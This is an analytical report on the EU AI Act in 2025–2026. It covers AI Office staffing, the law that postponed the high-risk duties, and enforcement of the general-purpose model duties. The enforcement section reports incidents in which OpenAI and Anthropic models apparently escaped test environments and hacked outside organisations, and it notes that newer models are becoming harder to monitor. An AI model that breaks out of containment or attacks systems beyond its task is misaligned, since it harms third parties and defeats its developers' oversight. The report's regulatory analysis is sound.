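The AI Office needs more staff for its wider role. In November 2025 it planned to hire 53 more people for centralised enforcement and for a sandbox, where companies test new systems under supervision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). Christoph warned in May 2026 that the added responsibilities would worsen an existing shortage of resources.

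The AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figures come from a 2026 reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to a member of the European Parliament.

On 28 July, five days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers over models, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Uuk reports that the New York Times gave a figure of about 40 for the safety unit in late September. These figures probably describe the same unit at different times. If so, the headline figure of 36 leaves out roughly three quarters of the office but includes the people who can judge a test for dangerous capabilities. Forkast, a trade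 news site, has since put the whole office at roughly 165.

The office has struggled to recruit specialists from the start. More than 100 days into its setup, it had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser, according to Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* reports that Delescluse later became head of AI safety.

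Money is part of the problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the British government's AI safety institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and that at least two people left the office for the institute in 2025. The institute has no comparable law to enforce, so the gap in funding for technical work may be even wider.

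Critics have proposed much higher staffing targets. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called in December 2024 for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units. In autumn 2026, after a series of hacking incidents involving AI, he said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for the technology.

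The amending law now requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither passage changes the EU's budget procedure, so neither guarantees any money. The office can also recover the costs of dealing with non-compliant AI systems from the companies responsible, but only after it has found a breach.

The office needs more than staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered an open letter in which civil society groups, politicians and researchers noted that the most demanding model duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example on computing power and test results. A small team can read a company's Model Report, but repeating the tests behind it also takes computing power and access to the model.

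Before the 2025 deadline, Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, asked governments for a full list of their national authorities and what each was responsible for. Comparing the staffing of a country like Ireland with that of the AI Office would be hard, because it would mean adding up the time that staff at 15 organisations spend on AI.

The AI Office's safety unit deals with the few companies that develop the most advanced models, while national authorities will have to cover thousands of providers and employers, many of them small. CMS doubts that most of these authorities could understand the source code they are entitled to demand. The authorities still have some time to learn, and member states compared their experience of market surveillance at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026.

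## The 2026 law that postponed the high-risk duties

National authorities have time to prepare because the EU postponed the duties they will supervise. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. The Commission had ruled out any delay a year earlier.

### The campaign to "stop the clock"

On 3 July 2025, a group of European chief executives published a letter asking Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act. They wanted the pause to cover both sets of duties, according to *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). The duties for general-purpose models were to begin 30 days later, and the first high-risk duties in August 2026.

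RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50 signatories, four of them associations or joint initiatives. Several of the companies had a direct interest in the high-risk rules. Personio sells HR software, Philips makes medical devices, and BNP Paribas and Axa work in banking and insurance, where the Act covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Mistral and Black Forest Labs develop AI models.

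The signatories accepted the Act's principles but complained that the EU's rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex, and that companies could not reasonably implement them in the time left. They also complained, fairly, that the Code of Practice for model providers had still not appeared by 3 July. It came out a week later, and Mistral had signed it by 1 August, four weeks after asking for a two-year pause in the duties the Code covers. The technical standards for high-risk systems had also missed their deadline, and no comparable document was about to take their place.

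The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters "There is no stop the clock" and said there would be no grace period or pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. He based the refusal on the deadlines in the Act, which the Commission was legally obliged to uphold. Only the Parliament and the Council can change dates in a regulation, but the Commission could propose a change and had not ruled that out. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* described the refusal as the position "at this stage". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to seek a pause if standards and guidelines were not going to be ready.

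### The Commission's conditional clock

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. By then, the standards had also missed their second deadline. The proposal would also give providers of generative AI systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to start marking their output. It would not change the date of the general-purpose model duties, which had already applied for 109 days.

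Rather than simply choose later dates, the Commission wanted to tie the start of the duties to the arrival of the documents that firms needed. European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a comparison of the negotiating texts dated 8 May, sets out how this would have worked:

1. The standards bodies and the Commission produce measures that help firms comply. These could include harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines.
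2. The Commission adopts a decision confirming that adequate measures are available.
3. The duties for Annex III systems start six months after that decision, and those for Annex I systems twelve months after it.
4. If the Commission adopts no decision, or adopts one too late, the duties start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

If the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that enough support was available, the maker of the hiring tool would have had to comply from 1 August 2027, and a manufacturer of medical devices from 1 February 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the deadline for the hiring tool, because the six months would have ended after the final date.

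This design would have spared firms from having to meet a duty before anyone had explained it, unless the final date arrived first. It would also have let the duties start early if the work went well. But the Commission did not define "adequate", and it listed only what the supporting measures "may include". It could therefore have waited for standards in all ten areas or decided that a few standards and some guidelines were enough. Firms would have had to guess when the documents would be ready and how many the Commission would consider sufficient, and they might then have had only six months to act.

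### Why the legislators chose fixed dates

The Parliament and the Council each deleted the Commission decision and the two countdowns from their versions of the text, leaving only the final dates.

The governments' reasons appear in a Council working document of March 2026 that collects comments from 21 member states. Germany agreed that standards were indispensable and that the Commission's idea went in the right direction, but thought the mechanism would add complexity and prolong uncertainty. It thought only a fixed extension would let firms prepare properly. Ireland and Estonia also wanted fixed dates for legal certainty, and Denmark and Sweden supported the change.

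Germany also objected that the Commission alone would decide when the supporting measures were good enough, even though national authorities would supervise most high-risk systems. If the mechanism was kept, Germany wanted the member states to have a say through the AI Board and the criteria to be written down.

Not every government wanted the same dates, or a postponement at all:

| Text or position | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
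|---|---|---|
| AI Act of 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission, November 2025 | 6 months after a decision, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after a decision, by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Germany, February 2026 | 12 months later than in 2024 | 12 months later than in 2024 |
| Austria, February 2026 | No change, but penalties later | No change, but penalties later |
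| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Austria's suggestion resembled the 2024 Act's approach to general-purpose models, whose providers had duties for a year before the Commission could fine them. Austria argued that during such a period national authorities could give guidance or ask for corrections. This would have kept some protection in place from August 2026. But the plan required working authorities, and most member states, including Austria, had none. Firms would have had a legal duty without standards to follow and, in many countries, without an authority to consult.

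Choosing fixed dates over conditional ones probably made little difference to when the duties will start. By October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard, and nine of the ten areas were unfinished. Unless it had been willing to call that adequate, it would have struggled to adopt a decision before June 2027, and the final dates would have applied. Fixed dates let firms know in advance when the duties would start.

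The final text no longer guarantees that standards and guidelines will be ready before the duties start. Estonia wanted to oblige the Commission to provide both before the new deadlines, with time for firms to adjust. Denmark noticed that the Council's draft would postpone the Commission's deadline for guidelines on classification along with the duties they explain, and asked for the guidelines at least six months before the duties start. The final text does not postpone that deadline, a change that came from the Parliament. The legislators also set dates in 2027 for the guidance on product law and on post-market monitoring. They set no date for the standards, and wrote only in recital 40 that the Commission should have supporting measures in place in due time, so the duties will start even if those measures are not ready.

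### Eight months from proposal to law

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the law |
| 13 March 2026 | Council adopts its negotiating mandate |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position; negotiations begin |
| 7 May 2026 | Provisional agreement |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the agreement |
| 29 June 2026 | Council approves it |
| 8 July 2026 | Signature |
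| 24 July 2026 | Publication in the Official Journal |
| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force |

The dates up to the agreement come from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and later dates come from the published law. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) dates the agreement to 6 May, the day the negotiators had scheduled for their last meeting. The member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May.

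The European Parliament and the Council had the same new dates in their texts by 26 March. The law took another 123 days to enter into force because the postponement was part of a larger package. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight changes for companies to prioritise, including new bans and a wider role for the AI Office. The bans apply from 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

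The negotiators had agreed on most of the text by 17 April, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* reported that a further round of talks then failed and that Virkkunen had to assure the public that a deal was still likely. One large difference between the two positions concerned regulated products. Unlike the Council, the Parliament wanted to stop the high-risk rules from applying directly to twelve groups of products, from toys and lifts to medical devices, and to deal with their AI through the law for each product.

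In February, Finland warned that adding new bans to the package would push its adoption closer to August, even though companies needed to know well in advance what would apply. That is roughly what happened. For most of the first half of 2026, the maker of a hiring tool had to choose between paying to meet an August deadline that would probably move and counting on legislators to postpone it in time. The agreement in May made a timely postponement much more likely, but the August deadline remained law until 27 July.

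The legislators left themselves so little time that they also had to shorten the wait between publication and entry into force. An EU law normally enters into force on the twentieth day after its publication, which would have been 13 August. The duties for Annex III systems would then have started on 2 August and stopped eleven days later. To prevent this, the legislators cited urgency and set the third day after publication instead.

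### What moved and what did not

The duties for Annex III systems moved by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The gap between the two dates shrank from a year to eight months. For Annex III systems, the delay was two-thirds of the pause that companies had asked for in the 2025 letter.

In recital 2, the legislators blamed late standards and late national arrangements for "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". In recital 40, they wrote that these delays "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the duties. The second reason is more serious. A heavy burden might justify financial help or simpler forms, but a duty that nobody is ready to explain or supervise may not work at all, however much firms spend on it.

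The 2026 law did not change the date when the general-purpose model duties began to apply, 2 August 2025. Legislators amended other parts of Article 113, which contains the Act's timetable, but not point (b), which sets that date. Fines on model providers also became possible in August 2026 as planned. Some industry lobbyists were still asking in 2026 for the pause to include general-purpose models, but they did not succeed.

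Point (b) also contains the deadline for appointing national authorities. Germany, which had missed it, asked for an extension or a period in which the Commission would not start infringement proceedings, and Ireland wanted the idea considered. The legislators did not change that deadline either, so governments that had failed to appoint supervisors remained in breach, although the firms waiting for those supervisors got more time.

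The law postpones the rules on classifying systems as high-risk, on the high-risk systems themselves, and on the companies that provide or use them. The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, so governments and assessors can use the extra time to prepare.

The legislators moved machinery to the part of Annex I where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. For example, if a factory robot uses AI to stop its arm when a worker comes too close, its manufacturer will follow the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add requirements for such AI to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, human oversight, quality management and incident reporting. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act and still benefit from a presumption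 of conformity.

This was a compromise on the Parliament's much broader plan. The other eleven groups of products stay under the AI Act, and the Commission can switch off individual requirements where a product law already protects people equally well. A robot maker will have one main set of rules to follow. Its duties should stay much the same in substance, but the Commission must write another set of technical rules before the deadline.

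### Systems already on the market

For some systems, the postponement may become a permanent exemption. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system put on the market before its duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. In 2024 the legislators set the cut-off for this exemption at 2 August 2026, but in 2026 they tied it to the start of the high-risk duties, so postponing the duties also postponed the cut-off.

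If the hiring tool's provider sells the first copy to a private employer on 15 November 2027, the high-risk duties that start 17 days later do not apply to the tool. The provider needs no conformity assessment, and the employer has none of a deployer's duties under the Act. Recital 39 extends the exemption to every unit of the same type and model, so an identical copy sold to another company in 2029 is also exempt.

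If development takes eight weeks longer and the first sale is on 10 January 2028, the provider must meet every requirement before that sale, from bias checks on the data to the CE marking, even though the software and the risk to applicants are the same. Each employer must also arrange human oversight and tell applicants about the tool.

In March 2028 the provider redesigns both versions to score video interviews as well. This is very probably a significant change, so the November 2027 version loses its exemption and the provider must bring it into full compliance, including a conformity assessment. The January 2028 version was already subject to the duties and may need a new assessment.

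Smaller changes are harder to judge. Article 111(2) refers to "significant changes" in design, while recital 39 protects a system as long as its design "remains unchanged". Fixing a display error should not end that protection under either wording. Retraining the tool on a year of new hiring decisions, or replacing its underlying language model, could alter who gets an interview without changing anything a recruiter sees. The legislators gave no measure of significance like the Commission's computation threshold for modified general-purpose models.

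The exemption gives providers an incentive to get a first unit onto the market before December 2027, even if the product would benefit from more testing. It also gives them an incentive to leave an exempt product unchanged. A provider that discovers a bias in its ranking method might hesitate to rebuild the tool if the new version would have to meet all the requirements. Many exemptions will probably not last long, because software businesses change their products often and customers may insist on a compliant tool. However, the Act requires an exemption to end only if the system is meant for use by a public authority. In that case, both the provider and the deployer must take steps to comply by 2 August 2030.

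Spain objected to this in the negotiations, arguing that it would leave old systems without effective oversight. It proposed that all old systems should comply by August 2030, whoever uses them. Spain called its proposal highly desirable but not a condition of its support, and the legislators did not adopt it. The exemption dates from 2024, but the new cut-off extends it to hiring tools, credit scoring systems and other Annex III products put on the market during a further 16 months.

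The effect on regulated products may be larger. If each group of systems has its own cut-off, which is the natural reading, the one for Annex I systems has moved from the shared date of 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2028. On that reading, two more years of products can qualify, although the duties for these systems were postponed by only one year.

### For and against the delay

Most stakeholders welcomed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, but the AI proposal and its companion proposal raised concerns about fundamental rights, according to a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The briefing also mentions a risk of upsetting the balance legislators struck in the original negotiations.

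The practical case for delay was strong by the spring of 2026. A firm trying to comply by August would have had no cited standard, no final guidelines on classification and, in most countries, an incomplete set of authorities. Small firms would have struggled most, because they could least afford to build their own case for compliance from the text of the Act. Estonia similarly described standards and guidelines as what makes affordable compliance possible.

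The delay mainly harms people who had no part in causing it. For 16 more months, job applicants rejected by a hiring tool cannot rely on the Act's requirements for representative data, human oversight or notice that the employer used such a tool. EU data protection and equality law still apply, but they do not require the provider to test the tool before selling it. Austria said during the negotiations that its concerns about protecting citizens and consumers remained unresolved. The EU's two data protection bodies, which issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026, and civil society groups also raised concerns about protection.

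To reduce the harm from the delay, the legislators added Article 4a, which allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data where bias testing strictly requires it and other data, such as synthetic data, would not do. Testing a hiring tool for ethnic bias, for example, may require data on applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law generally prohibits firms from using. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. According to recital 9, the legislators wanted providers to be able to use this permission while they prepare for the high-risk duties. Firms can therefore already look for bias, but the Act does not yet require them to.

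Another criticism is that delay alone does not solve the problem that caused it. The maker of the hiring tool will have to meet largely the same requirements in December 2027 that were due to apply in August 2026. Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether such a tool is fair, and will not settle the question in an extra 16 months. The legislators simplified some matters, including the definition of a safety component and the paperwork for small firms, but did not make the central requirements for data and accuracy more precise.

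This criticism is right that the subject is difficult, but it underrates how much more time can help. The standards committee needs to agree on methods that firms can apply and authorities can check, which it can do without settling the academic debate about fairness. It has already finished its first standard. The delay was justified if the standards bodies, the Commission and the governments use it to complete their work. Otherwise, applicants will have lost 16 months of protection with little benefit.

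### The risk of a second postponement

When the legislators set the new dates, they again did not make sure that the standards would exist by then. At the pace of the first standard, a draft would have to enter its public enquiry by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by December 2027. If important standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027, firms will be able to repeat the arguments they made in 2025 and cite the 2026 postponement as a precedent.

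The Commission's conditional timetable would not have removed this risk, because it had the same final dates. Only a timetable with no final date would have removed it, but that would have let a standards committee hold up an EU law indefinitely, perhaps with help from companies that preferred not to be regulated.

A second postponement would have to be proposed early. The first took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, with a shortened final step. At the same pace, a new law would have to be proposed by 27 March 2027 to take effect by 2 December. The Commission would have to decide many months before it knew which standards would be ready. A short law that changed only the dates could pass more quickly, because the dates were among the points on which the Parliament and the Council already agreed in 2026.

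There are also reasons to expect the dates to hold. Firms will have at least one cited standard and a long set of draft guidelines, neither of which existed when the Commission proposed the first delay. The legislators chose the latest dates in the Commission's proposal and wrote in recital 40 that they wanted to avoid further delays. A second delay would also be unfair to firms that had spent money to meet the new deadline.

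If a small provider with a limited budget suspects that the dates will move again, it may decide to wait, as it would have been right to do in early 2026. If many providers wait, few will be ready in December 2027, and that will become an argument for more time. The Commission could weaken this suspicion by publishing a schedule for the remaining standards and saying what it will do if one is late. For the most important gaps, it could begin drafting common specifications in 2027, a step it has so far avoided.

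## Enforcement of the model duties since August 2025

The postponement did not affect the model duties, but calling them "in effect" can mean that they apply, that the Commission can enforce them, or that companies comply with them. A company that released a new model in October 2025 had to publish a summary of its training data, but the Commission could not compel it to do so until August 2026. These dates do not establish whether the company has published an adequate summary.

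The dates are easy to establish. Evidence about obedience is patchy, and much of it comes from officials describing documents that outsiders cannot read.

### A year of duties without sanctions

In the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and providers discussed how the providers assess and reduce systemic risks and how they could do it better. The European Commission names no company in its account of these talks and gives no example of a practice that changed. Until August 2026, a company that sent the office less than the office wanted risked little more than a poor relationship with its future supervisor.

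The Commission confirms that the office also received information from providers during the year, but does not say how many models with systemic risk they notified. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the notified models with those that have probably passed 10^25 operations. The Commission adds that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, which anyone can check. In the Commission's own judgement, they are also implementing it.

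The office also held such talks in the taskforce of Code signatories. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, about two weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. At the meeting, the office explained how companies can learn about risks by analysing how people use a model after release, since tests before release will miss some of what users do.

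The participants then discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks, which cover cases where a competitor deploys a potentially unsafe system and the company considers going ahead with a more capable model in response. The AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The clauses are a weak point in any system where companies set their own limits, because the limits will not hold for long if each developer may relax them because another has.

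The office also reviewed a copyright measure that requires signatories to let rights holders find out which web crawlers they use for training. Publishers need the crawlers' names to block them. Signatories must also make public whether those crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages crawlers should leave alone.

On 24 March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) quoted an AI Office official who wanted providers to prepare more actively. The official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones had hesitated to share information, including through the summary of training data. The summary had by then been a legal duty for almost eight months for models released since August 2025.

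The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, remembers the office as very cooperative that year. His account is consistent with the other one, because the office could not impose anything and so had to be pleasant, while large companies that knew this could take their time.

### The powers, from mildest to most severe

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to begin enforcement by requesting information under Article 91 of the Act. It can ask for technical documentation, a Model Report or details behind the training summary.

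If the answers are not enough, or if the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. The panel has 60 independent experts and first met shortly before August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. To support its testing, the AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI systems, to its long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser.

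*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can evaluate a model. The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, including access beyond what the company's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds so that a company cannot frustrate a large test by answering slowly. It can also make the company switch off logging of the Commission's queries. A developer that could read those queries would learn what the officials were looking for and could prepare the model for the next round.

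The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically rule an expert out. According to Christoph, very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, so a strict reading of these criteria would leave few candidates.

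Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to meet a neglected duty or reduce a particular risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before using this power, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue in which the company offers commitments, such as giving a model's hacking abilities only to customers whose identity it has checked. The Commission can make such commitments legally binding and end the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

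A Commission order to withdraw a model would work best if customers reach the model through the developer's servers. If the developer has published the weights, copies will stay on other people's computers despite the order.

The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening a formal case. It can do this if it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

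### Failures that carry a fine of their own

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The legislators listed four grounds in *Article 101*, and for each the company must have acted intentionally or negligently:

- It infringed the Act's rules for model providers.
- It failed to answer a request for documents or information, or its answer was incorrect, incomplete or misleading.
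- It failed to carry out a measure that the Commission required.
- It refused the access needed for an evaluation.

A company can therefore face a fine for withholding a document even if nothing is wrong with its model. The system relies on documents, so a company with something to hide would otherwise do better by withholding them. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failures involving information and access, but the article sets the same ceiling for all four grounds.

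For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which Christoph puts at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Below that turnover, the maximum is a fixed €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined nine months of revenue. The 3% rate is lower than the maximum under the EU's data protection law (4%) or the Digital Services Act (6%).

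Before it can fine anyone, the Commission has to go through a procedure that it laid down in the implementing regulation:

1. It opens proceedings. It can request information, evaluate a model or require measures without taking this step.
2. It sends the company its preliminary findings.
3. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can now ask to see the Commission's file, though other firms' business secrets normally go only to its outside lawyers and experts.
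4. The Commission either adopts a fine or closes the case by a decision. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the company breaks its commitments or turns out to have supplied misleading information.

The Commission published these rules on 21 July 2026, and they entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers they regulate.

The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. If a company's inadequate testing ended on 1 October 2026 and the Commission sent the company a request on 1 March 2028, the Commission would have until March 2033. Further requests could extend the deadline, but normally not beyond October 2036.

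The AI Act does not exempt conduct before August 2026 from fines, but it delayed the Commission's power to impose them until 2 August 2026. A company whose breach began and ended in the year before that date would surely argue that the Commission cannot punish it afterwards. No case has tested this argument. The Commission can more easily punish a breach that continued past that date.

### The first formal requests

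The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the recipients included some developers of the most advanced models, but she named none. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately say whether the Commission had contacted them.

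On safety, the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models, physically and digitally, from theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

These extra questions went to providers of models with systemic risk. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. It approached developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered its earlier, informal questions about copyright.

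The Code had 21 full signatories in September. Even if all of them received the AI Office's copyright questions, at least ten other companies that had not signed the copyright chapter received them too. Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office now expects every provider to have checked which duties it has, written its documentation, appointed a representative where it needs one, and either signed the Code or found another way to meet each chapter.

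Not every developer of an advanced model received the safety questions. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them over the previous months. Talking to the office evidently helped those companies in practice, but the public cannot tell whether a company avoided a formal request because its safeguards were good or because it had kept officials well informed.

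Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission can follow a simple request with a formal decision compelling an answer. Euractiv describes a similar escalation here, in which the Commission can send a second request if a company does not reply, then fine the company if it ignores that one. Article 101 as worded does not require a second request before a fine, so the extra step looks like a choice.

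### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's most serious inquiries concern two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that Virkkunen had confirmed this at a summit in Dublin. The AI Office had first reviewed documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to the summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In Dublin, Virkkunen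 said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. The August letters covered the same subjects, so she may have been referring to both rounds.

In November, according to Uuk's summary, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also wanted information on reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, a problem that extends beyond the two incidents and could undermine the companies' safety measures in general.

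Both companies have replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against them and could open these the same month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has therefore used its mildest power and, as far as is publicly known, none of the others:

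| Power | Provision | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents or information | Article 91 | Several rounds since 24 August |
| Evaluate a model | Article 92 | None announced |
| Require measures, up to withdrawal or recall | Article 93 | None announced |
| Impose a fine | Article 101 | None announced; proceedings reportedly in preparation |

### Whether the Act covers a failed test

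The Commission may lack jurisdiction over the two incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers contested the Act's reach. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents took place during tests. A company could argue that legislators meant to exempt experiments in its own laboratory, even those that go badly.

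People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code requires signatories to assess risks including loss of control. If an agent escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's computers, the developer probably misjudged what the agent could do or how well the environment would contain it.

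The Commission's options may depend largely on which models escaped. If a model was already on sale in the EU, the exemption for pre-release research would do little to protect its developer, and the Commission could treat the incident as evidence about a product that customers were using. If the model was an unreleased prototype, the Commission would have to connect the test to the developer's duties for other models or persuade a court to read the exemption narrowly.

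The Commission has reason to pursue the point even if it might lose. If the exemption covers everything that happens before release, a prototype could attack a European hospital during a test and its developer would have broken no rule of the AI Act, though the laws on hacking and damages would still apply. If a court confirmed that reading, legislators could at least change the text. But a defeat on jurisdiction would be damaging for an office bringing its first case, which may explain why it has spent two months asking questions.

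OpenAI disclosed the hack in July, before the Commission could fine anyone, so a case built only on the escape would face the unresolved question about conduct in the first year. The Commission could avoid that question with a case about how the company assesses and contains such risks now, and answers to the November questions about changed practices would provide evidence for it.

### What is known about compliance

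How far outsiders can judge a company's compliance depends on the duty:

| Duty | Who can check it | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | Anyone | Many summaries thin or missing, according to Euractiv |
| Copyright policy | The AI Office; rights holders in part | Questions to more than 30 companies; answers not public |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Those firms | No outcomes announced |
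| Safety framework and Model Report | The AI Office; anyone, if the company publishes them | Most large developers signed the Code; the office still had questions |
| Reports of serious incidents | The AI Office | Two incidents known from company disclosures |

The training summary is the easiest of these to check. Euractiv found that many developers had published only sketchy information or none, which agrees with what the AI Office official said in March. The companies had an official template, and filling it in required no new research, so their reluctance probably has more to do with what the summaries would reveal. Rights holders could use a list of scraped websites in court, and competitors could learn from it.

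These reports cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate. The Commission chose the recipients of its copyright questions partly because they had been silent, so they are not a representative sample of the industry, and receiving a question does not prove a breach. Nobody has published an official list of the companies with duties, so the number of missing summaries cannot be expressed as a share of the total.

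A missing summary may also be lawful, because older models have until August 2027 to comply. A company with both old and new models may have to publish summaries for only some of them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which date applies to each model and to document their reasoning. An outside researcher measuring compliance would also have to work out the date for each model, and companies do not always make release dates clear.

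Public documents, such as those researchers compared with the Code's third draft, give some indication of how a company intends to meet the safety duties. It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether a developer ran the tests it describes, and ran them well. The summer's incidents are evidence of this, since both companies had signed the safety chapter and had the staff and money to follow it, yet each lost control of an agent. That does not prove a breach, because the Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks, not to prevent every failure.

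### Self-reporting and the pace of enforcement

Critics mainly complain that the regulator depends on the companies it supervises for information. After the hack of Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. 高 (2026) reports his criticism in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. According to a headline that Euractiv links to, OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Benifei may therefore be objecting to the order of events, but the information came from the company either way.

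Three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, organised the open letter asking the EU to build its own capacity to check companies' claims. In the letter, they also ask the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step the case warrants, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them.

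The AI Office calls dialogue its "first tool of choice". It announced before August that it would continue the technical compliance dialogues, might intensify them, and would use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough. This is a reasonable way to begin with the safety duties, because methods for testing dangerous capabilities are still developing and both officials and developers have much to learn. A court might overturn a fine for missing a standard that nobody had settled. Companies will also disclose less if they expect to be punished for every problem they admit.

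The argument is much weaker for the training summary. An official can check in minutes whether a company has published one, and by August 2026 providers of new models had had a year to do so. If the Commission is still discussing missing summaries in 2027, companies will reasonably conclude that this duty is optional.

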